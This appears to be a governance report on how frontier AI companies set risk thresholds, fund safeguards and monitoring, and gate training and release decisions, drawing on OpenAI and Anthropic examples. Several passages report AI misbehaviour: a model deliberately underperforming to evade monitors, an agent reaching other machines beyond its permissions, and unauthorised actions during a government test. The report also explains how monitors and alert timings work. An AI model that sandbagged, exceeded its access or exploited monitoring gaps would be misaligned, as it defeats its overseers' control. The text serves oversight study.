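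Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research allows an earlier response. It covers a doubling in the rate of progress that the company either observes or expects, if automation is a plausible cause. Anthropic revised the threshold in April and July 2026 and admitted that it had been hard to put into practical terms.

For biological and chemical threats, OpenAI measures how much help a model gives beyond the tools available in 2021. If it compared each model only with the previous one, each increase in risk might look small even as the total grew.

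### What counts as evidence

Before releasing a model, OpenAI runs automated tests and compares the results with scores, set in advance, that suggest the model may have reached a threshold. It tests a version that hardly ever refuses and gives it the best software tools available, because a determined attacker would look for similar advantages. OpenAI still treats the results as a minimum estimate of what the model can do. If the Safety Advisory Group wants more evidence, it can ask for slower work, such as laboratory studies or attacks by human experts.

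A low score is weaker evidence that a model lacks an ability if the model can deliberately do badly. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra could do this undetected when researchers pushed it to evade their monitors. OpenAI's framework offers two responses, finding a better way to draw out the ability or assuming a cautious upper estimate of it. Leaders should choose between them before testing, because everyone who wants to proceed will welcome a low score.

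Safeguards need pass marks as well. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests that tried to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Roughly one attempt in twelve still succeeded, so without a pass mark, people could disagree about whether the improvement was enough. OpenAI has other protections behind the refusals, so the figure does not settle whether Astra was safe to release. OpenAI's framework asks staff to set an effectiveness threshold for each safeguard and to report the remaining risk and any limitations in the evidence.

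Sometimes the evidence is late, incomplete or disputed. OpenAI has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence. On 7 August it did so with Astra and paused internal work on the model that did not meet stricter security controls, according to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

Counting missing evidence against a model is a sensible default, but OpenAI says it has done this "out of an abundance of caution", not as a rule. If it were an automatic rule, the company would find it harder to abandon quietly, and the team that wanted to continue would have a reason to get the tests finished. A named official could grant a short extension when the problem was trivial, and record why.

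### How early the warning has to come

Even a good threshold is of little use if a model reaches it before the safeguards are ready. A company therefore needs a lower warning level at which it starts building the safeguards. How much lower depends on how fast its models improve, how often it tests them and how long the safeguards take to build.

A company can work this out roughly using effective compute, the computing power used in training adjusted for better algorithms. In Anthropic's example, a company triples its computing power in a year and becomes three times as efficient at using it, so its effective compute grows ninefold. Suppose this company tests its models every two months and needs six months to build safeguards. In the worst case, a model passes the warning level just after a test on 1 January. The company finds out on 1 March and has the safeguards ready on 1 September, eight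 months after the model passed it.

Over eight months, effective compute grows by 9 to the power of 8/12, or about 4.3 times. The warning level must therefore sit about 4.3 times below the danger level, the point at which the model needs the safeguards. In general:

**Required gap = yearly growth ^ (months between tests and finished safeguards ÷ 12)**

The months here include both the longest wait for a test and the time to build the safeguards. If the pace of progress doubles, the company makes two years' progress in one, so its yearly growth rises from a factor of 9 to a factor of 81 (9 × 9). The same eight months then require a gap of about a factor of 19.

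| Situation | Time needed | Gap at 9-fold growth | Gap at 81-fold growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests every two months, safeguards take six months | 8 months | 4.3 times | 19 times |
| Safeguards take three months longer | 11 months | 7.5 times | 56 times |
| Company has prepared, so safeguards take two months | 4 months | 2.1 times | 4.3 times |

If the safeguards slip by three months after the company has set its original warning level, the model reaches the danger level on 1 September and the safeguards arrive on 1 December. If the company carried on, its model would be at 1.7 times the danger level by then with ninefold growth, and at three times with 81-fold growth. If the company's written default is to stop, it loses three months instead of exposing other people to more risk.

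In the last row, a company whose progress doubles in speed can keep the same warning level only if it halves the total time it needs, from eight months to four. With tests every two months, this leaves two months for the safeguards, so the company has to finish most of the work before the warning.

More frequent testing also narrows the gap, but when Anthropic ran comprehensive assessments every three months, it found that its teams were spending their effort on repeating tests instead of improving them. In 2024 it switched to running them after either a fourfold rise in effective compute or six months of improvements made after initial training. In the example, waiting six months for a test and another six for safeguards would require a ninefold gap, equal to a full year's growth.

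Anthropic also dropped a sixfold buffer from its testing method in 2024 because it did not think the science of testing could support a precise figure. If the buffer was measured in effective compute, it would last almost ten months if effective compute grew ninefold a year, but less than five months if it grew 81-fold.

The calculation assumes that models improve smoothly, but they often don't. A new run might use ten times the effective compute of the last one and pass both levels between scheduled tests, so the company would have to test partway through the run. Particular abilities can also improve much faster than effective compute grows. Digital Watch's *OpenAI outlines safeguards as AI cyber capabilities advance* reported that OpenAI's success rate in capture-the-flag exercises, which are practice hacking challenges, rose from 27% in August 2025 to 76% in November. A company that tested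 every two months might have seen only one result in between.

OpenAI acted before it had confirmed that any of its models was High. In December 2025, Bloomberg Government reported that the company was assuming new models could reach that level (Coulton, 2025). OpenAI released the first model it treated as High for cybersecurity in February 2026, and six months later, in August, it could not rule out that Astra was Critical. If it had waited for the February release to begin six months' work on safeguards for Critical, it would have had no time to spare.

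### Limits for abilities that nobody has seen

The main objection to writing limits in advance is that nobody can specify the right tests and safeguards for an ability that does not exist yet. Anthropic made this argument in 2026, in the rewritten policy that also removed its promise to pause. It said it could not give "highly specific advance detail" on which tests would show that a model had crossed a threshold or which safeguards would make the model safe.

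Anthropic's early policies defined safety levels with specific lists of controls. In 2024 it stopped relying on tests specified in advance because they could miss new risks or signal danger too early, and because the best tests changed too often for its board to approve each one. In 2025 it dropped a commitment to define the tests for each safety level by the time it developed models at the level below. By 2026 it considered lists of controls for future models "overly rigid".

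This experience deserves weight, and even Campos and colleagues, who favour early limits, give an example that supports Anthropic's point. A model that can read very long documents may help with a biological weapon by using information supplied during a conversation. A risk assessment based only on what the model learned in training would miss this. But Anthropic also benefits from flexibility, because its judgement is harder for outsiders to check than a fixed list.

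One reply is to write provisional standards and improve them. OpenAI's assessment of Astra shows how this can work. Astra scored 100% on a public test of its ability to exploit known software flaws, but OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the answers in training. OpenAI built another test from 20 more recent flaws and had experts assess the model against a well-defended browser and operating system, but it did not change its definition of Critical. The board can approve a definition based on what a model could do in the world and let staff replace the tests.

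Safeguards can be provisional too. The controls OpenAI announced on 7 August included isolated test environments, restricted network access, encryption of the model's weights and more monitoring. Little of this was specific to Astra, so security staff could have written most of it into the 2025 framework as a minimum and added to it when they knew more. Campos and colleagues think companies can do most of the preparation before training, including forecasting the safeguards they will need, though measuring the finished model and searching for unexpected risks would have to wait.

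A company could loosen a provisional standard just as a model is about to fail it. Anthropic says it will try not to weaken its published safety goals simply because it cannot meet them. Under a firmer rule, the safety officer could tighten a standard at once, but loosening it would need the board's approval, and the looser version would apply only to later models.

A company can also stop without knowing which safeguards it will need, as in OpenAI's halt at Critical. Because being unprepared means stopping, executives have a reason to start work on safeguards early. However, a stop with no conditions for ending it is hard to sustain. Executives would have to invent those conditions while an expensive model sat idle, under the same pressure that setting limits in advance should reduce. A default of stopping therefore works better alongside a provisional standard than as a substitute for one.

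Anthropic proposes replacing fixed lists with arguments for safety. For models with extensive access to sensitive systems, it recommends that the developer make a strong argument that the models will not carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely. At first the developer might show that the models are not capable of such sabotage. Later it might rely on monitoring, restricted access and evidence about how the models behave. The developer has to show this but can choose how, so the argument can take account of a danger that nobody had foreseen.

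It also lets the company persuade itself more easily. Anthropic acknowledges that developers may disagree widely about what makes a good assessment, and ultimately wants third parties to decide which arguments are adequate. Until then, its chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer normally judge Anthropic's own arguments. The board could make that judgement more independent by choosing an outside reviewer before a run begins and agreeing to stop the run if the reviewer finds the argument inadequate.

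## Paying for safeguards in the same decision as the training run

An outside reviewer who can stop a training run needs computing power for tests, staff to answer questions and time in the schedule. If the company has already promised all of these to other projects, the reviewer will either report late or approve a model on too little evidence. Most written limits also depend on resources. For example, a rule that staff must monitor a model does little if nobody has set aside chips to run the monitoring software.

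Before July 2026, OpenAI had publicly stressed the importance of monitoring models in internal use. But Not For Private Gain quotes a later statement from the company acknowledging that its monitors "did not run on the evaluations in this incident". Extending the monitors afterwards took a lot of computing power and engineering time, though cost may not have been the reason they weren't running.

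Directors can make such gaps less likely by refusing to approve spending on capability separately from spending on safeguards. Management would bring them one proposal covering the training run, the safeguards it needs, the staff to operate them and the time to test them. If the total was too high, management would have to propose a smaller run.

### OpenAI's pledge of 20% of its computing power

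OpenAI's experience with its Superalignment team suggests that a public promise of resources is weaker than a joint budget. OpenAI set up the team in July 2023 to find ways to control AI systems more intelligent than all humans combined. It promised the team, over the next four years, 20% of the computing power it had secured by then. Less than a year later, it disbanded the team and moved its roughly 25 members to other work.

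Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, reported that the team never received anything close to that amount. It had to compete for a share of OpenAI's ordinary computing budget, which leaders reassessed every quarter. Researchers could ask for extra chips between budgets, but senior managers routinely turned the team's requests down. Kahn relied on about six anonymous sources, and OpenAI did not respond to the story. Jan Leike, who had led the team with OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever, wrote publicly after resigning that "sometimes we were struggling for compute". In April 2026 Tech Brew cited a New Yorker report that the team got around 1% to 2%, on the oldest hardware.

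OpenAI's pledge of 20% of the computing power it had secured by July 2023 was hard to enforce because the wording didn't specify how much the team would receive each year. One of Kahn's sources said nobody had told the team whether it meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or very little until the last year.

The pledge also applied only to computing power that OpenAI had already secured. If the company used 100 units in the first year and doubled its use every year, five units a year would be 5% of the first year's total but only about 0.6% of the fourth year's. OpenAI could therefore keep a pledge that sounded like a fifth of its effort while devoting only a very small share to it.

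The team also depended on Sutskever's influence. According to Kahn's sources, he was the only member with enough standing to argue successfully for computing power, and he stopped working at the company after he voted to dismiss Altman in November 2023. Five sources said the shortage then got worse, while another said it had existed from the start. On either account, the team had no protected budget when the company refused its requests.

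A better pledge would specify the number of chip-hours for each quarter, the type of chip, and who could release or withhold them. It would also require the chief executive to tell the board when the team received less than promised, so that the board could act after a single quarter.

Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, answered Leike by arguing that safety work should be tied more closely to the models under development, with a "very tight feedback loop" and rigorous testing. They had a point, because a separate research team can spend its whole budget without making the next model safer. But safety staff inside product teams still need chips, and their share is harder to see when it comes from the same budget as everything else.

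A fixed percentage for safety lets managers relabel ordinary product work as safety, since some work, such as training a model to follow instructions, serves both purposes. It also rewards spending, so a team that found a cheaper filter would appear to care less about safety. A board would do better to fund a list of safeguards that must work by certain dates, and keep a smaller reserve for research whose results nobody can schedule.

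### Working out what monitoring costs

OpenAI estimated in August 2026 that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power used for the inference it covers, which gives companies a useful starting figure. Monitoring is an ongoing expense of using current systems and is unrelated to the 2023 pledge, which was for research into future ones.

The system first uses small detectors to examine the model's internal activity at every token (a word or part of a word) it produces. They pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which use much more computing power to study the model's actions, its available reasoning and the whole sequence of events. A workload that raises many alarms therefore probably costs more to monitor than one that raises few. OpenAI says the cost varies substantially.

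OpenAI requires this monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, if the model is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For Astra, the monitoring covers any use with tools. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* noted that the company had not said what share of its total computing power the monitoring uses, so outsiders cannot calculate the full cost. A spokesperson said OpenAI would not pass the cost on to customers, so the company has to cover it from its own budget.

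A constructed example shows how this cost affects a training run. In reinforcement learning, part of the computing power produces the model's attempts at tasks, which is inference, and part adjusts the model afterwards. Suppose that 60% of a run's computing power goes on inference that the company must monitor, and that monitoring adds 20% to that portion. Each unit of the run then costs an extra 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12 units:

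**Size of run = budget ÷ (1 + share monitored × cost of monitoring)**

With a budget of 100, the company can afford a run of 100 ÷ 1.12, or about 89 units. If managers forget the monitoring and plan a run of 100 units, they will overspend by 12. The result changes with the share of the run that needs monitoring and with the cost of the monitoring itself:

| Share of run monitored | Cost of monitoring | Run that a budget of 100 buys | Overspend if a 100-unit run leaves monitoring out |
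|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 20% | 94 | 6 |
| 60% | 20% | 89 | 12 |
| 100% | 20% | 83 | 20 |
| 60% | 40% | 81 | 24 |
| 100% | 40% | 71 | 40 |

A company that includes monitoring in its plan still needs a reserve. If it plans an 89-unit run and monitoring costs 40% instead of the expected 20%, the total is about 111 units, and the run is over budget again.

The timing of the shortage matters as much as its size. A company that plans a 100-unit run without budgeting for monitoring will run out of money when the run is about 89% complete. With the model almost finished, managers can then find more money, stop early or switch off some of the monitoring. That last option is the cheapest and the hardest for directors to notice.

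The company must pay for staff as well as computing power. To meet OpenAI's half-hour limit on the most serious alerts, the safety, security and research teams must each have someone available day and night. Keeping one person from each team at a desk at all times would take about 13 people working 40 hours a week, not counting cover for holidays and sickness. People on call from home could cover some of this, but the company would still have to hire and train them before the run.

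Companies also need to budget time for safeguards. OpenAI said that meeting its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", including its two-week pause in training. When it moved projects to more secure computing environments, it put safety and alignment work first. That is encouraging because safety researchers got priority when secure computing power was scarce, the reverse of what the Superalignment team had described. A company could set the same priority in its budget in advance.

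The best time to reserve resources for safeguards is when the company orders its chips. If the board approves an order without deciding how to divide the chips, product and research teams will have planned to use them all by the time anyone asks for some for monitoring. When it approves the order, the board could set aside a share that only the safety officer can release. It could also hold back most of a run's computing budget until the officer confirms that the monitors work, which would give the people who want the run a reason to help finish the monitors.

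### Escalation of commitment

Even with a good budget, somebody may have to stop a run after the company has spent most of the money. The executive who approved the spending usually knows the project best, but may find it hard to admit that the spending was a mistake.

In *Knee-deep in the big muddy* (1974), which appeared in a journal in 1976, Barry Staw examined how personal responsibility for a decision and the decision's results affect people's commitment to it. In his experiment, 240 business students played a financial executive at a fictional company with two divisions. Half of them chose which division would receive $10 million for research and development, while the other half learned that another executive had already chosen. Staw then told some students in each half that the chosen division had since done well, and the others that it had done badly. All the students then divided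 another $20 million between the two divisions.

Of the four groups, students who had made the first choice themselves and seen it go badly gave the chosen division the most, about $13 million on average. The other three groups averaged between roughly $8 million and $9.5 million, so failure alone made little difference when somebody else had made the choice. Staw attributed the larger amount to self-justification, in which people put more into a failing decision partly to show that they were right to make it.

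Later evidence is less consistent. A 2012 meta-analysis by Dustin Sleesman and colleagues, which statistically combined the results of many earlier studies, found that people who were responsible for the first decision did escalate more on average. However, FORRT's *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, an entry in a database of repeated experiments, lists two attempts to replicate Staw's study. One, from 2021, failed, and the other, from 2022, had mixed results. Journals are also more likely to publish positive findings, so the average in a meta-analysis may be too high. The effect is probably real in some settings, but it is probably smaller and less dependable than Staw's figures suggest.

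The experiment also differs from a training run in that Staw's students were deciding about a declining business, while an AI company may have to stop a model that is doing very well, because its abilities have become dangerous. Its executives would then have no failure to justify, and would be tempted more by the income they expected from the model. But they may have told investors and staff that the run was safe, and would have to take that back.

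The 2022 replication tested whether giving the decision to a new person reduces escalation. Its results were mixed, so this change may not be enough on its own. The new person may rely on the same staff for information and want the same product. Handing over the decision is more useful if the company has written down in advance what would stop the run and if the new person can get evidence without going through the project's managers.

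The research therefore gives moderate support to a rule that whoever approved the spending should not be the only one to decide whether to stop the run. The commercial pressure on that person is a stronger reason for the rule, and would be even if Staw's result had never been replicated. The executive should still explain the technical evidence and propose what to do, since nobody else may understand the run as well, but someone who did not approve the spending should have to agree before the run continues.

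### Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap

Anthropic tries to secure resources for safeguards by publishing goals with deadlines. Since February 2026, its Responsible Scaling Policy has required a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of planned improvements in security, safeguards, alignment and policy. Anthropic hopes the list will act as a "forcing function" that makes departments cooperate on work they might otherwise put off. In the policy, Anthropic admits that this work may require sacrifices from several departments and can conflict with the company's short-term need to compete and earn money.

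All full-time employees, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust receive the full roadmap, and the public receives a redacted version. Anthropic must also discuss any changes and missed goals in its Risk Reports. An employee who needs help from another department can therefore point to a deadline the whole company knows about, and a manager who misses it will have to explain why.

In May 2026 the company moved the deadline for a set of experimental security projects from 15 May to 30 September, to free resources for broader security improvements. In October it reported that it had largely finished the projects. One was a prototype of a highly secure research environment, but most of the effort had gone into measuring how much the security would slow researchers down, and the company had not focused on the accompanying physical protections.

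This is good evidence that the roadmap makes some resource decisions visible. But the published explanation compares one safety project with another, so outsiders can't tell from it whether Anthropic could have finished both on time by taking engineers or chips from model development. The roadmap should make that choice easier.

Anthropic finished another goal early when it built an automated system to look for ways around its filters against biological weapons. It compared the system's results with those of outside experts competing for rewards. The system matched or beat the best human entry in all 24 comparisons and took one or two days, while the competition took weeks or months. Safeguards can become cheaper, so a board should review safeguard budgets as well as protect them.

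The company also stopped routinely checking samples of its training data against the principles it sets for its models. The checks had found nothing that existing reviews had missed. Ending a redundant control frees money for a better one, but a check can also find nothing new because it isn't sensitive enough. Before cutting a safeguard for this reason, staff could plant a few known problems in the data and see whether the check finds them.

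The roadmap's main weakness is that its goals are "not hard commitments". The public goals have deadlines but no budgets, and missing one does not delay a model. The dates may also be too late. Anthropic considers it plausible that AI could automate the work of large research teams as soon as early 2027, but it aims to make most of its broader security improvements by 1 July 2027. If the company tied each goal to a level of capability as well as a date, faster progress would bring the deadline forward.

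### The dispute over OpenAI's preparedness team

OpenAI's preparedness team assessed whether its models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that the company had disbanded the team at the end of July, shortly after the attack on Hugging Face. Constantin (2026) repeated the report in *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* and then added OpenAI's response: "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." The Financial Times had not withdrawn its story by then.

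Both sides agree that senior staff within existing teams had taken charge of particular subjects, such as biological risk and cybersecurity. OpenAI said that these leaders all reported to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. According to Engadget's *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026), the only change to the team was that Dylan Scandinaro was no longer head of preparedness. Constantin found no sign that anyone had lost a job.

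Whether preparedness work kept its resources matters more than whether OpenAI still had a team for it. Specialists who sit with cybersecurity engineers may notice problems sooner. But if each specialist has to ask a different manager for chips, nobody may know how much the company spends on preparedness in total. Constantin concluded that no single team now had the complete picture. OpenAI could reasonably reply that Jain has it if Jain also controls the budget, but neither account makes clear whether that is the case.

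The change came during a period of turnover in which OpenAI's previous head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, also left. Earlier in 2026, Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported that OpenAI had moved the seven members of another group to other teams. That group promoted the company's mission and did not test models, so its closure is weak evidence about preparedness. Directors could settle the matter by asking how many staff and how much computing power were devoted to each catastrophic risk before and after July. If OpenAI published even rough totals, outsiders would not have to guess from job titles.

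### Staff for the safety committee

The directors who oversee safety need their own resources. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has legal powers over releases, but its members are part-time. When Astra's test results arrived in August, a committee like this would have needed someone to read the logs, question the methods and perhaps repeat a test. Without its own staff, it would have had to ask the managers whose work it was reviewing.

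In September 2026, Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that OpenAI's nonprofit had anyone dedicated to overseeing the commercial company, although it had hired people for grants and general operations. The nonprofit also had no chief executive. Under the 2025 agreements with the attorneys general, the commercial company must supply the resources and personnel that the nonprofit reasonably needs for its mission, so the committee has good grounds for requesting staff. The committee may already have staff whom OpenAI has not disclosed, and Not For Private Gain asked the company to publish figures.

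Paul Christiano, who joined the committee that month, had led alignment research at OpenAI and evaluated frontier models for the US government. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) hoped to provide "expertise and assistance in a critical moment". The OpenAI Foundation, as the nonprofit is now called, announced the appointment without mentioning any new staff. An expert director can ask much better questions but would struggle to check the answers alone, especially while holding another job. Two or three full-time analysts, whom only the committee could hire or dismiss, would cost very little compared with a training run.

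### Pay and safety

Little is publicly known about whether executives' pay at these companies depends on how well they manage risk. Many employees hold shares, whose value may rise when a model is released and fall when it is late. Even if a safety budget covers all the chips and salaries needed, the people who spend it may therefore still have a financial reason to hurry.

In the clearest public example of pay affecting safety, pay discouraged people from criticising the company openly. Kahn reported in 2024 that OpenAI's exit agreements let the company take back shares that former employees had already earned if they criticised it. Some of the people who described the Superalignment team's shortage of chips stayed anonymous partly because they feared losing their shares. Altman said he had not known about the provision, that OpenAI had never enforced it, and that the company was changing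 its paperwork.

Linking bonuses to safety is difficult because a bonus for having few incidents would give managers a reason not to report them. It would be safer to reward managers for having safeguards ready before a run begins, provided that someone outside the project tested the safeguards. The board could also delay part of an executive's pay for several years and cancel it if the executive had hidden a serious risk or moved money out of the safeguards budget without approval. OpenAI has agreed to have a compensation committee of independent directors, which would be the natural body to set these terms.

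## Making the decision before training, internal use and release

A company that has paid for safeguards still has to check that they work before each new step. When developing a frontier model, it can stop to do this at least three times: before a large training run, before staff begin using the model, and before customers get it.

### Why a gate at release comes too late

By July 2026, OpenAI had begun limited internal use of a model trained for long, open-ended tasks. The model's persistence gave it more chances to take unwanted actions, according to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026). OpenAI paused access after the model failed in new ways that its pre-deployment tests had not caught.

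OpenAI then built new monitoring and tested it by replaying a small set of the situations where the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and the company judged the ones they missed to be minor. In one of these, the model noticed that a computing resource had disappeared. It connected to other machines running under its user's name, and tried and failed to get into other employees' machines.

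A release gate would not have prevented the problem, which arose during internal use. A gate before internal use would also have let the model through if it relied only on the existing tests. It helped that OpenAI started with limited access and was willing to withdraw it. Other companies could approve internal use in stages and use the record of each stage to decide whether to approve the next.

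The July attack on Hugging Face exposed a similar gap. OpenAI later concluded from its own tests that the safeguards then on its released models would have prevented the attack. If so, the company already had adequate protection but had not applied it to the test in which the agents were working. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* points out that models in development may not yet have completed their safety and alignment training, so they may need that protection more than finished models do.

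Early gates have a drawback, which is that the evidence is thinner. Before a run starts, nobody can test the model it will produce. Each gate therefore needs different questions:

| Gate | Evidence available | Main dangers | How far the company can reverse the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | Forecasts, results from earlier or smaller models, tests of the training environment | The model acts outside its environment, or somebody steals it | It can stop the run, but cannot undo what the model did outside |
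| Before internal use | Tests of the trained model | The model damages or evades the company's own systems | It can withdraw access, but must trace what the model produced |
| Before release | All of the above, the record of internal use, and tests of filters against misuse | Customers misuse the model, or it misbehaves across many users | It can withdraw access, but cannot undo what users have done |

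### Preparing the evidence

The team that wants to go ahead is usually best placed to prepare the evidence, because it knows the system. For training runs, OpenAI's September 2026 guidelines call for structured documentation that would ideally amount to a safety case. Safety cases are usually about deploying a system in a given context, as Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) explain in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*. It is harder to make one for a training run because the system keeps changing. The safety case must cover the training process and the computing environment as well as the model.

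The documentation must cover how training discourages misaligned behaviour, how the company contains the model, and how it monitors what the model does. Staff have to check the training tasks for flaws that could lead to reward hacking. They also look for signs that a model has recognised a test and changed its behaviour. OpenAI wants to keep tamper-proof records of what its agents do so that investigators can later reconstruct events.

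The team also has to decide what its argument covers. Safety engineers do this by drawing a system boundary around everything the designer is responsible for, as Long (2026) explains in *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem*. Some risks go unaddressed if the boundary is too small, while the designer has to answer for things outside its control if it is too large. OpenAI's monitoring before July had too small a boundary because it left out some of the work in which models used tools.

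Long, a doctoral student in safety assurance, thinks it is unclear how to apply these methods to advanced AI, or whether they work, because attempts immediately run into unsolved scientific problems. OpenAI partly agrees. It acknowledges that safety cases for AI are hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new complexity. An incomplete safety case is still worth writing because reviewers can see which steps lack evidence, but it does harm if the company treats it as proof of safety.

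The easiest way to argue that a model is safe is to show that it cannot do the harm in question. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Buhl, Korbak and colleagues, 2024) gives developers a template for arguing this about cyberattacks. Once the model gains the ability, the team has to show instead that its safeguards will hold, which depends on how attackers and the model behave. Directors should ask early on when the team expects this to happen, because it will need time to prepare the harder argument.

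Anthropic's periodic Risk Reports cover the company's models together, which lets readers see the overall risk and saves staff from repeating the same analysis. OpenAI's approach gives decision-makers evidence about each run when they are deciding on it, but it creates more paperwork, which reviewers may stop reading closely. A company could combine the two by keeping a full report up to date and, before each run, adding a few pages on what has changed.

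### Challenging the evidence

People who have spent weeks arguing that a training run is safe are badly placed to find the flaws in their argument. Under OpenAI's guidelines, a different employee challenges the safety case and separately assesses the risk in a dissent report, and the training team has to respond. Anthropic has a similar internal review for its Risk Reports.

The dissenter's separate assessment is especially useful because a team can answer ten small objections one by one and leave the impression that nothing is wrong. If the dissenter's risk estimate is five times the team's, the reviewers have to find out why.

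At OpenAI the documents then go to senior leaders, each of whom can veto the run. Suppose that three reviewers each have a 60% chance of noticing a serious flaw. If they work independently, the chance that at least one notices it is 1 − 0.4³, or about 94%. If they all read the same summary and overlook the same thing, the chance stays close to 60%. Extra reviewers add little unless they have different sources of information, such as the dissent report.

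Vetoes also stop some safe work. If each reviewer wrongly objects to one safe run in ten, three independent reviewers will block about 27% of safe runs. A company can tolerate this if it settles most objections within days, but not if each one takes a month.

According to 卜, OpenAI wants the executives responsible for a run to answer for its safety case and any incident response, and wants this to count in their performance reviews. That gives the executives a reason to want a sound argument. It may also tempt them to pressure the dissenter, so somebody outside the project should choose the dissenter and assess that person's work.

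### Giving and recording an answer

The decision-maker should receive the safety case, the dissent report and the team's reply in full, along with the limits the company set earlier and a list of any overdue tests. The request also has to be specific. Permission to train up to a stated amount of computing power is better than permission to "train the next model", because a run can last for months and its risks can change. Reviewers can then look again before the run goes past that amount.

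Unconditional approval covers only the requested step. Approval with conditions is often better. For instance, when OpenAI prepared to release Astra in September, it planned to limit advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers at first. Each condition needs a person to check it and a date for the check. If a condition lapses, the work should stop without another meeting.

The decision-maker can also answer "not yet", as OpenAI in effect did when it held back its largest reinforcement learning run in August. The decision-maker should then specify what evidence is missing and set a date to reconsider. Without a date, a reviewer who dislikes a project can leave it waiting indefinitely. If the missing evidence isn't specified, the team may keep asking until the reviewers give in.

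A refusal ends the proposal. OpenAI's decision in late September not to release a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra, is a rare public example of one. After refusing one model, the company can still use what it learned in the next.

The written record can be short, but it should name the people who decided, because it is hard to hold anyone responsible for a decision attributed only to "the company". It should also include their reasons, any conditions and any disagreement. Under OpenAI's guidelines, internal oversight bodies such as the Safety and Security Committee have access to the safety case, and auditors have enough access to check its claims. Anthropic sends the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust the decision, the Risk Report and the internal criticism.

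### What reopens a decision

A company has to review an approval when one of the assumptions behind it fails. OpenAI wants a plan ready for pausing every affected run at once if staff discover a problem that could invalidate the safety case, such as a new security flaw. If nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert by the deadline, the run should pause automatically. This is a sensible default because otherwise the run would continue when staff missed an alert.

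Pausing a misaligned model may not be enough, because its influence could survive in other models it helped train. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026) that OpenAI also wants to identify everything such a model has contributed to, such as training data it generated or other models' work that it graded.

In November 2026, OpenAI said that it trains models in environments with no internet connection, and that work stops automatically if its monitors detect that a model has reached the internet anyway, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 (*OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内*, 2026). For research workloads, OpenAI said it can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction.

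Those 35 seconds begin only when the instruction to stop arrives. Under the system OpenAI described in August, the company aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitors detecting concerning activity. In the most serious cases, staff then had another 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm. A model could therefore continue for about an hour before anyone told it to stop. An automatic stop removes that delay, but only for events the company has anticipated.

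Three US government agencies, NIST, NSA and CISA, published voluntary advice on this in October 2026. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* recommends a written policy that sets out the intended response to each defined scenario, and systems that enforce the policy automatically. It also recommends running drills, and verifying and strengthening containment before agents resume work.

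The agencies apply some of this advice to near misses, meaning incidents that were reasonably foreseeable or imminent but did not happen. A near miss is a good reason to reopen a decision. For example, if an agent finds an open route to the internet but does not use it, the claim that its environment is closed is still false.

Companies can also review decisions at fixed intervals. To comply with European rules, OpenAI reassesses at least every six months whether its reports on its most capable models need updating. It must update them sooner if further training changes a model's abilities or new integrations raise the risk, according to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*. Scheduled reviews work best as a backstop for changes that nobody noticed, because a company can go from first suspecting a dangerous ability to clearing the model for release in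 under four weeks, as happened with Astra.

Anthropic also paused training of unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents in July, rather than waiting for its next scheduled report. In one incident, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a British government test, as Nolan (2026) reported for Fortune. Anthropic told Axios that the pauses, which applied to some training environments, gave it time to introduce real-time monitoring and strengthen its sandboxes (*Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, 2026). The company had previously argued that it had no immediate need to pause as capabilities rose, as long as it followed its safety guardrails. The incidents suggest that its procedure needs a written trigger for pausing between reports.

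### The decisions about Astra

OpenAI's handling of Astra shows how several of these decisions can overlap:

| Date in 2026 | Finding or decision | Effect on the work |
|---|---|---|
| After the July attack | OpenAI tightens security in its research environments | It stops research runs in which frontier models could execute code or reach the internet, then examines them one by one. It also pauses reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release for two weeks. |
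| 7 August | OpenAI announces that it cannot rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra | It pauses work on Astra that does not meet stricter controls and monitors all of Astra's work with tools |
| 18 August | OpenAI reports on its progress | A significant number of workloads and the largest planned reinforcement learning run remain on hold |
| 28 August | New requirements for the large run are in place | OpenAI restarts the run but holds back some smaller experiments |
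| 1 September | OpenAI concludes that Astra is Critical and that its safeguards are sufficient for release | Release can go ahead, with limits on advanced cybersecurity work |

After several days of tests, OpenAI concluded on the evening of 6 August that it could not rule out the Critical level, and it announced this the next day. It also voluntarily told the White House that it planned to delay the release, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*. OpenAI restricted the model without waiting for proof that it had reached that level, as a cautious procedure should lead a company to do.

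More evidence arrived over the following weeks, including a test in which Astra found and used two previously unknown security flaws. By September, OpenAI no longer needed to presume that the model was Critical. The company had to show that people could not easily misuse Astra and that it could contain the model if Astra acted harmfully on its own.

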